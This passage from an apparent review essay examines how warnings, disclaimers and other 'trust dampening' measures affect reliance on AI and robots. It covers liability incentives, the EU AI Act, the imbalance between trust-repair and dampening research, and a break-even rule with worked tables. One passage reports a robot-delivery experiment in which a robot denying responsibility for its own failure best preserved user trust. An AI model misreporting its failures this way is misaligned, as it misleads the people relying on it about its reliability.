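Even when no rule requires it, liability can give developers a reason to keep people from relying on their systems' errors, because they may have to pay for the harm. In the Air Canada case, a tribunal made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. But for medical advice, it is often unclear whether developers, institutions or users are responsible, and doctors who rely on an AI's mistake remain liable for what happens to their patients, as Reis and colleagues note. Liability then puts more pressure on doctors than on developers.

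A company's choice of warning depends on what protects it from legal claims. In a hypothetical example, a company can display either a small notice that costs nothing and prevents no harm, or a targeted warning that each year prevents $1 million in harm but costs the company $300,000 in lost business. If either one protects it from claims, it will choose the small notice. If it has to pay for the harm whichever it displays, the targeted warning saves it $700,000 a year.

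Even that incentive is one-sided, because liability can lead a company to address overreliance while leaving it no reason to care about underreliance. Suppose the targeted warning also leads people to reject good advice, which does them $900,000 worth of harm. The company would still choose the warning, since people who ignore a correct answer rarely sue the company that gave it. The total costs would then exceed the benefit by $200,000.

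Product liability law commonly treats a failure to warn and an unsafe design as separate faults, so a warning does not necessarily excuse a design that could easily have been safer. Consumer protection law mainly addresses what companies claim about their products, as in California's action over the name "Autopilot". It can stop a company from inflating trust, but it doesn't usually require the company to lower trust that users formed on their own.

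Fear of liability can't easily explain why medical disclaimers declined, because lawyers would traditionally advise a company to include more of them. A statement that a chatbot is not a doctor may help in court. Companies may have thought the risk of lawsuits was small, or that their terms of service protected them enough.

### A duty to warn and a duty to show that the warning works

A company can fulfill a duty to warn by displaying text, which an inspector can check from a screenshot. Even a line of small type at the end of Google's summaries might pass. But to show that a warning works, the company has to measure what people do after seeing it.

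Article 14 of the EU AI Act could be read as requiring providers either just to warn overseers about automation bias or to actually reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will adopt the first reading and do no more than give overseers a paragraph about the bias. They reject that reading because the article requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. In their view, a provider that never checks whether its measures work has not met this requirement.

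The stricter reading is harder to enforce. If an official approves one wrong recommendation, nobody can tell whether the official relied on the system too much or would have made the same mistake alone. A pattern over many decisions would be better evidence, but courts usually deal with particular cases. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at the times of approvals to see whether reviewers had paid attention. People may also disagree about the right answer to some questions, such as whether a hiring process was fair.

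Companies could collect better evidence themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a bank plants 20 wrong recommendations among 180 sound ones, before and after it adds a notice about automation bias. (It would have to intercept the planted errors before they affected customers.)

| | Sound recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
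|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 171 of 180 (95%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 179 of 200 |
| After the notice | 135 of 180 (75%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 147 of 200 |

The bank has met a duty to warn. Its staff now catch four more of the planted errors, but they also reject 36 more sound recommendations. A report that counted only the planted errors would show an improvement. A duty to show that the warning works would have to cover both the errors caught and the sound recommendations rejected, or it would reward the bank for making its staff suspicious of every recommendation.

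A test with twenty planted errors is too small to measure a change reliably, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would want to impose the cost of such testing on every high-risk system. They propose instead that technical standards refer to current research, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

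Regulators sometimes let a company introduce a safeguard before they ask for proof that it works. NHTSA did so with the Autopilot recall. It opened its query months after Tesla began sending out the new alerts, and by then some drivers of updated cars had crashed. If a company had to test a warning before release, it could use a simulator or a test track, where researchers can record drivers who notice the danger in time as well as those who don't.

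## Why researchers study trust repair more than trust dampening

Academic researchers in robotics have also put far more work into restoring trust than into lowering it, even though, unlike companies, they don't lose customers when people trust a machine less.

Trust repair is itself a young subject. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (Pak and Rovira) traces research on machines that repair trust back only to about 2015. In 2018, *Toward an Understanding of Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Baker, Phillips and colleagues) still set out directions for future work. Experiments surged soon afterwards. *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) found 22 studies of physical robots that tried to repair trust, and the full number was higher because the review left out chatbots. Nesset's doctoral thesis, *Building and breaking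 trust* (2025), reports five studies on robots' failures and attempts at repair. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly let its partner down, and offering compensation restored trust best.

Research on excessive trust looks thin by comparison. In 2021, *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, reported that little research existed on what happens when people trust robots too much. The experiments they cite mostly show that overtrust occurs, rather than test ways to reduce it. In one, by Salem and colleagues, people carried out a faulty robot's odd requests even when this damaged property or leaked information. The paper's six-item research agenda includes deception, liability and public education, but not how a robot could lower a user's trust. In 2023, Jelínek and Fischer wrote that researchers still knew little about how to regulate trust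 in practice.

Nobody seems to have counted how many studies try to raise trust and how many try to lower it. The nearest figure comes from *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023), which covers 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. Only 14%, or about nine papers, examined overtrust, undertrust or distrust in their own right. This figure combines too much trust with too little, so it doesn't measure dampening. It also leaves out relevant work, because the reviewers sorted papers by method, with cognitive forcing and training about a system's shortcomings in one category and uncertainty cues in another.

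### Dampening under other names

Many researchers test dampening without using the term. Most of the experiments on disclaimers, hedges and forced pauses come from human–computer interaction, where researchers usually call this work reducing overreliance or calibrating trust. Villavicencio and colleagues, for instance, sort calibration methods by whether they give people information, make them think or teach them skills. All three kinds can lower trust, but a search for "trust dampening" would miss nearly all of this research.

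The imbalance may be reversed in research on AI advice, where the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported overreliance more often than underreliance. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) also found many efforts by driving researchers to assess and reduce unwarranted trust.

The gap is therefore widest in robotics. Direct tests of a robot's dampening messages are few and small.

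Few studies of either repair or dampening follow trust over a long period. Pak and Rovira note that repair experiments tend to look at short-term trust. Of the user studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 63% measured trust more than once, but only during a single task. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies. This shortage probably holds back dampening more than repair, because overtrust may take weeks of success to build up, whereas a robot can break someone's trust in a minute and an experimenter can study the repair in an afternoon.

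### A failure gives repair a starting point

Esterwood and Robert define repair as an effort to restore trust after someone has broken it or seems to have. An experiment follows almost directly from this definition. A robot fails and apologizes to some participants, and the researchers compare how much each group trusts it afterwards. Twelve of the 22 studies tested apologies. In most of them, the researchers also made the cause of the failure clear to participants.

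According to Aroyo and colleagues, people who overtrust a system either don't notice its errors or don't adjust their trust when they do. As a result, nothing happens that would prompt a robot to say something or a researcher to hand out a questionnaire.

The two subjects do differ in this way, but the claim that this steered researchers toward repair is conjecture. It can't be the whole explanation, because experimenters can create the missing event. The Berlin group built missed alarms into its spacecraft simulation, and Victor and colleagues put a garbage bag in the path of a car that would not brake.

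### Showing that trust is too high

To show that people trust a system too much, researchers need to know how often the system is right. As a shortcut, *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) proposes treating the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust and moderate to high trust as healthy. It draws on surveys in which people watched a short video about facial recognition for police or about biometric payments. But someone who trusts a system "moderately" may still overtrust it if it is usually wrong.

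Even experiments on calibration often can't detect overtrust. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers most commonly check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose one program is right 90% of the time and another 60%, but people estimate 95% and 85%. They pass this test, although they overestimate the worse program by 25 points. If a warning lowered both estimates by five points, both would be more accurate, but the test would show no improvement because the difference between them would stay the same.

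Only 18 of the 96 papers compared people's reliance with an ideal level. In one, by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could leave some to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could work out from the aid's reliability how many images participants should hand over, and so tell overreliance from underreliance.

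This requirement is a serious obstacle outside the laboratory, where a system's error rate may be unknown, but a smaller one in experiments, because researchers usually set the error rate themselves.

Repair researchers need the same information to judge whether trust should be restored, but they can report success without it. Esterwood and Robert sort the outcomes of the 22 studies into trust, acceptance, how humanlike the robot seemed, and performance, with no category for whether the robot deserved the restored trust. Nineteen studies measured trust or behavior related to it, and only two measured performance.

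Trust dampening looks harder to study than trust repair, partly because dampening researchers have to show that trust was too high, while repair researchers seldom have to show that it was too low. Leaving out that check matters because a robot that fails and then denies responsibility may keep trust that its user had good reason to withdraw. In the robot-delivery experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, and denial was best at preventing its loss.

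Even by this easier standard, repair doesn't work very well. A meta-analysis by Esterwood and Robert compared repair with doing nothing across 22 studies with 3,763 participants (described in Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Repair had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and said that researchers need to "pivot". One option is to prepare people for failures, although the evidence that this makes trust more resilient is still weak.

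### Wanting people to use the machine

The best-documented reason for the imbalance is that some researchers set out to raise trust because they want people to adopt a technology. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded many health papers from their survey because the studies were designed to increase trust regardless of what the system could do, and only two medical papers remained.

Wischnewski and colleagues speculate that people generally trust automated health systems too little. If so, raising trust in an accurate system could help patients, but researchers who ignore accuracy can't tell whether raising trust helps patients or misleads them. Research on driving may have developed differently because crashes make the harm from overtrust hard to overlook, but this is also a guess.

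Designers get similar advice. Mehrotra and colleagues found that most industry guidelines on human-centered AI aim to build trust, which suits companies that want more people to use their products. Only Google's guidebook discussed how to calibrate it, for example by telling users what a system can't do. Policymakers also connect trust with adoption. The European Commission, as Aroyo and colleagues quote it, called trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of digital technology. (The Commission was writing about systems that deserve trust, which is a different aim from making people trust whatever is on sale.)

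The same goal has shaped research on explainable AI, which tries to show people why a system produced an output. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) found that work in this field emphasizes preventing disuse and neglects overtrust. (Roel Visser is not the de Visser who named trust dampening.) Researchers often assume that a good explanation increases trust, but an explanation can also expose a mistake. The paper that introduced LIME, a popular explanation method, gives an example where an explanation shows that a prediction rests on the wrong cause. Yet the paper's general discussion of the benefits of explanations refers to "getting humans to trust" machine learning. A researcher who counts only increased trust as a success would have to count the LIME example as a failure.

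There is little evidence that funders prefer research that makes technology more popular. The Commission's statement is about policy and doesn't show which projects received grants. Military sponsors have an obvious interest in soldiers who don't follow faulty machines, and military tasks are among the most common in the studies that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed. The German Research Foundation has even funded work arguing that people should distrust AI more. Sorting funded projects by whether they aim to raise or lower trust would test the idea.

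### Methods borrowed from human relationships

Robot researchers took apologies, denials, explanations and promises from studies of how people regain one another's trust. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found that most studies of trust repair with robots reuse strategies from repair between humans. Researchers therefore had methods to test and some predictions when they began a repair experiment. People less often try to make others trust them less, which may be why there was no similar list of methods for dampening. Dampening research can still borrow from human relationships, since the term itself came from research on couples.

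Pak and Rovira's theory, which treats trust repair as a form of persuasion, could also apply to dampening. If a message contains real information, and the listener is willing and able to think about it, any change in trust should last and repetition should strengthen it. A bare apology gives the listener little to think about. It may still work, but its effect should be brief and weaken with repetition.

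Pak and Rovira mention dampening as one of four kinds of action in the 2020 model but develop only repair. Their reasoning about repair should also apply to warnings, since both are attempts to persuade. If so, "this answer may be wrong" should become less persuasive after many repetitions, while a message that explains where a system fails should have a more lasting effect on people who have time to consider it. Pak and Rovira don't draw this conclusion, and testing it would require an experiment that compares the two messages over many uses.

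### Whether distrust needs its own research

Peters and Visser argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) that the neglect of overtrust began with the concept of trust that researchers adopted. In 1995, Mayer and colleagues published an influential model of trust within organizations, which defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" that party. Automation researchers drew on this model, and AI researchers then drew on their work.

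Peters and Visser object that this concept is useful for preventing disuse but not overtrust. Raising people's willingness to rely on a system makes them less likely to neglect it, but lowering that willingness only reduces reliance in general. To reject only the system's errors, people need to recognize reasons not to rely on it in particular cases.

They therefore propose studying distrust, meaning skepticism and watchfulness, as a separate dimension. On this view, low trust is not the same as high distrust, and a person can be high in both trust and distrust. For example, an editor may give a talented reporter the most important stories and still check every quotation.

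If trust and distrust are separate, common questionnaires miss part of the effect of dampening. The most frequently used scale for trust in automation has 12 items, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest. Suppose a new display helps people notice a chatbot's errors. They may become more watchful but also more willing to use the chatbot, because they can now check it. The two changes could cancel out in the total, and the display would seem to have had no effect. Spain and colleagues analyzed answers to this scale and found that the trust and distrust items formed two related but separate groups.

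There are good reasons to doubt that distrust is a separate attitude. Peters and Visser acknowledge that direct tests are scarce and that much of the work treating trust and distrust as two dimensions repeats common-sense assumptions. Answers to negatively worded questions can also group together just because of the wording. Lee and See's idea of specificity may explain why someone trusts a system on some tasks and checks it on others, without a second dimension.

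Encouraging distrust may not help either. Peters and Scharlau told participants to be skeptical, but this didn't improve their decisions. It also didn't noticeably raise their distrust, so the experiment can't show how greater distrust would have affected them.

Researchers can follow the most useful part of the proposal without settling how many dimensions there are. They can measure trust and also record how often people check a system's output and whether they check more when the output is wrong.

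## When dampening helps and when it causes disuse

Dampening helps overall when it prevents more harm from wrong advice than it causes by discouraging people from following right advice. The table compares both effects across the main cases. The figures are percentage-point changes relative to people who didn't get the intervention or, for debugging, to the same people before it.

| Intervention | Varies with the likelihood of error? | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Duration measured |
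|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues: disclaimer, reasoning questions | No | −12 | +5 | About 10 minutes |
| Vicente and Matute: general warning | No | −9 | 0 to −2 | About 15 minutes |
| Kim, Liao and colleagues: "I'm not sure", placed at random | No | About −15 | About +2 | 8 questions |
| Buçinca and colleagues: cognitive forcing | No | −16 | −5 (estimated) | 12 questions |
| Puppart and Aru: lesson on ChatGPT's errors | No | −7 | −18 | 8 puzzles |
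| He and colleagues: debugging exercise | No | +3 | −8 | About 50 minutes |
| Reichenbach and colleagues: early failure | No | −15 | Not measured | About 2 hours |
| Victor and colleagues: training on a car's limits | No | Not measured | Not measured | 30 minutes |
| Srinivasan and Thomason: arguments matched to trust | No, varies with the user's trust | −14 (when trust was high) | +21 (when trust was low) | 30 problems |
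| Bo and colleagues: highlighted words, reasoning questions | Yes | −18 | −14 | About 10 minutes |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: uncertainty score | Yes | +3 | −6 | One session |
| Okamura: cue after poor choices | Yes | −22 | +4 | 24 inspections |
| Kox and colleagues: drone that states its certainty | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | 3 floors of a building |
| Tesla: added Autopilot alerts | Partly | Not measured | Not measured | About 4 months of crash reports |

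In Okamura's experiment, accepting advice means leaving the inspection to the drone's software. Many of the changes could be due to chance, and the tasks differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking.

Interventions that vary with the likelihood of error did not consistently do better. Okamura's cue worked well, but it used exact knowledge of when the software would fail, while the highlighted words and the uncertainty score relied on a language model's own confidence.

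No experiment in the table recorded acceptance for longer than about two hours. Raees and Papangelis likewise found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops as people keep using a system.

### A break-even rule

When a person and a machine disagree about a decision with two options, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the share of these disagreements in which the machine is right. Let *a* be the drop in acceptance of wrong advice after an intervention, and *b* the drop in acceptance of right advice. The person avoids (1 − *p*)*a* errors and makes *pb* new ones, so:

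change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

If *a* is 20 points and *b* is 5, accuracy rises by 5 points when the machine is right in 60% of disagreements (8 − 3). It falls by 2.5 points when the machine is right in 90% (2 − 4.5). The break-even point is *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), or 80% here. If *a* equals *b*, the break-even point is 50%, so dampening helps only when the machine is wrong in most disagreements.

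The rule also works for all decisions together, as long as *p*, *a* and *b* refer to the same decisions. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove a version of it for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. For every 10-point drop in the share of advice they follow, such people lose 4 points of accuracy if the machine is right 70% of the time, and 8 points if it is right 90% of the time.

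Applying the rule loosely to the table gives a break-even point of about 76% for cognitive forcing and 28% for the Estonian lesson. If the table's figures are right, the debugging exercise and the uncertainty score would do harm at any value of *p*, and the disclaimer would always help.

These estimates overstate the benefit of dampening when a task has more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one. The Estonian students found the right answer after about a third of such rejections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who rejected a wrong suggestion were right 29% of the time. If a third of these rejections lead to the right answer, the break-even point in the example above falls from 80% to 57%.

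### Experts and beginners

The share *p* depends on the person as well as the machine. The next table assumes that the machine is right 90% of the time, that its errors are unrelated to the person's, and that *a* and *b* are still 20 and 5.

| Person's accuracy alone | Machine right when they disagree | Change in accuracy per 100 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | −1.4 |
| 80% | 69% | +2.7 |
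| 90% | 50% | +7.5 |

The same warning could therefore help a specialist and harm a beginner. The real difference may be larger, because specialists are probably also better at rejecting only the wrong advice.

In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) varied the AI's accuracy instead. They had 140 people sort news items into three categories, a task people could do alone with about 80% accuracy. The AI was right either 90% or 65% of the time, and participants knew which. It gave a recommendation, set out evidence for and against each category, or played devil's advocate by arguing against the person's choice.

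With the better AI, plain recommendations led to the most accurate final answers. With the weaker one, evidence on each category tended to work best, but the devil's advocate was the only approach it significantly outperformed. This is consistent with the idea that discouraging people from accepting advice helps mainly when the advice is poor. But each person sorted only 20 items, and the better AI was wrong on just two, so the results provide very little evidence about how people handle its errors.

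### Unequal costs of error

Counting correct answers treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a piece of wrong advice does harm *W* and rejecting a piece of right advice does harm *R*, the net benefit of dampening is (1 − *p*)*aW* − *pbR*. Dampening can therefore reduce total harm even when it lowers the number of correct answers, or increase harm even when it raises that number.

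At *p* = 90%, the intervention in the running example prevents 2 acceptances of wrong advice per 100 disagreements and causes 4.5 rejections of right advice. If the advice is a program's verdict that a scan shows no cancer, accepting a wrong verdict may leave a cancer untreated, while rejecting a right one leads to an unnecessary second scan. If the first mistake does 10 units of harm and the second does 1, the intervention prevents 20 units and causes 4.5, even though it lowers accuracy.

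At *p* = 60%, the same intervention prevents 8 acceptances of wrong advice and causes 3 rejections of right advice, which raises accuracy. But if a chatbot is telling people with chest pain to call an ambulance, rejecting right advice is the worse mistake. If it is ten times as harmful as accepting wrong advice, the intervention prevents 8 units of harm and causes 30.

A medical chatbot sometimes reassures people and sometimes alerts them to danger. A warning that makes people doubt its reassurances may save lives, but showing the same warning with its alerts may cause deaths by making people doubt those too.

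### What changes as AI improves

As *p* rises, dampening has to become much more selective, or the errors it prevents have to be much more serious than the ones it causes.

| Machine right when they disagree | Drop in acceptance of wrong advice needed to offset each 1-point drop for right advice | How many times worse accepting wrong advice must be, if *a* = 20 and *b* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point | 0.25 |
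| 80% | 4 points | 1 |
| 90% | 9 points | 2.25 |
| 95% | 19 points | 4.75 |
| 99% | 99 points | 24.75 |

A warning can lower accuracy even if it stops people from accepting any wrong advice. This would happen if people had been accepting 60% of wrong advice, the machine was right in 99% of disagreements, and the warning also made people reject an extra 1% of right advice. Researchers would struggle to detect this extra rejection, because they would need more than 8,000 independent decisions in each group to have a good chance of noticing a fall in acceptance from 95% to 94%.

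#### The case for worrying about underreliance

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported results for MAI-DxO, which diagnoses simulated patients step by step. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. General physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

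If the system's errors on the difficult cases were unrelated to those of the physicians with reference materials, the system would be right in about 90% of the cases where only one of them was right. If both tended to succeed on the same cases, this percentage would be even higher. In either case, an intervention with *a* = 20 and *b* = 5 would reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

However, TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases in hospitals, as 박 (2026) reports in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Against a specialist who was right 80% of the time, the system's share would be only about 55%, and the same intervention would help. The study was also a simulation and did not establish effects on patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Comparing the system's score with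 physicians' scores gives an idea of *p*, but not of how often physicians would accept its right and wrong advice.

#### Rare and serious errors

One reply is that rare errors are hard to notice and some are grave. People who check a system and find nothing wrong tend to check less, as they did on the imaginary safari. Even when the machine is right in 99% of disagreements, the intervention in the example is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice is at least 25 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. That could be true when the choice is between missing a heart attack and doing an unnecessary blood test, but not when the machine is recommending films.

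The reply also depends on dampening still working when errors are rare, and there is little evidence that it does. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people adopted 77% of right suggestions and 61% of wrong ones, but the AI was wrong on 76 of those 122 questions, so errors were common. The Berlin experiment with an early failure is closer to a test of rare errors, but its protection may have worn off after a long run of correct diagnoses.

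Bo and colleagues suggest that avoiding underreliance may become the priority once AI surpasses people, but that more capable systems will also need more oversight.

### When people stop using a system

Acceptance rates can't fully measure disuse, because participants in most experiments see the advice whether they want it or not, while real users can close the program. A user who accepted 80% of its right advice and 60% of its wrong advice accepts none after quitting, so *b* is 80 and *a* is 60. In two-option decisions, quitting improves this user's accuracy only if the program is right in less than 43% of disagreements.

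Some interventions seem to make people want to stop using the system. Participants in Ma and colleagues' study were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate, whether the AI behind it was good or bad. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlighted words rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain advice did.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed actual decisions to switch AI off. Nine teams of experienced trivia players competed with AI teammates whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. In one part of the game, an AI could answer for its team without the team's approval, and a wrong answer could cost points and shut the team out of the question. Teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game.

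The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, but the early errors were larger, averaging about ten questions.

A muted AI still gave suggestions in another part of the game, where the players made the final decision. There, teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct suggestions, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Being able to stop an AI from acting alone and still get its advice limits the harm from distrust, but a user who can only keep or delete an app doesn't have this option.

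### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

How well an intervention appears to work depends heavily on the measure, as the results for Bo and colleagues' highlighted words show. The last two rows treat the reasoning questions as if they had only two options.

| Measure | Plain advice | Highlighted words | Verdict on highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 56% | 38% | Better |
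| Right advice accepted | 66% | 52% | Worse |
| Appropriate-reliance ratio | 1.17 | 1.35 | Better |
| Correct answers if the AI is right in 50% of disagreements | 55% | 57% | Slightly better |
| Correct answers if the AI is right in 90% of disagreements | 64% | 53% | Much worse |

Raees and Papangelis's April 2026 review lists cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive influence on appropriate reliance. That classification is fair if the aim is to reduce overreliance, but people's total score hardly changed in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

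Researchers also disagree about which decisions to count when measuring reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe three views, which differ when, for example, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, a program suggests the same one, and the doctor keeps it. The traditional view, which ten of the 22 reviewed experiments take, counts this as overreliance because the doctor's final answer matches wrong advice. The appropriateness view, which another ten take, leaves the case out because the doctor and the program never disagreed. The dominance view, which two take, classifies it as "detrimental reliance".

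An analysis limited to disagreements can miss a benefit of dampening. A devil's advocate challenges people even when the AI agrees with them, so it may help them correct an error that both have made. In Ma and colleagues' study, people using the weaker AI did better on such cases with the devil's advocate than with plain recommendations, though the researchers did not test this difference statistically.

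Final accuracy includes those cases but doesn't show how people reached their answers. In a hypothetical example by Schoeffer and colleagues, two interventions both raise accuracy from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With one, people follow 30% of the advice, all of it right. With the other, they follow 90%, including all the wrong advice. The first group can recognize wrong advice but also rejects too much right advice. The second group improves only because it follows more advice from an AI that is usually right.

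In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of loss relative to a perfectly rational decision-maker. One comes from following too much or too little advice, and the other from failing to tell cases apart. For example, if a machine is right in 70 of 100 two-option disagreements with a person, someone who follows 60% of its advice at random gets an average of 54 right. Following all of it would give 70. A warning that lowers this person's reliance to 40% reduces the average to 46. If the person had been following all the advice, a warning could help only by helping them recognize some of the 30 errors.
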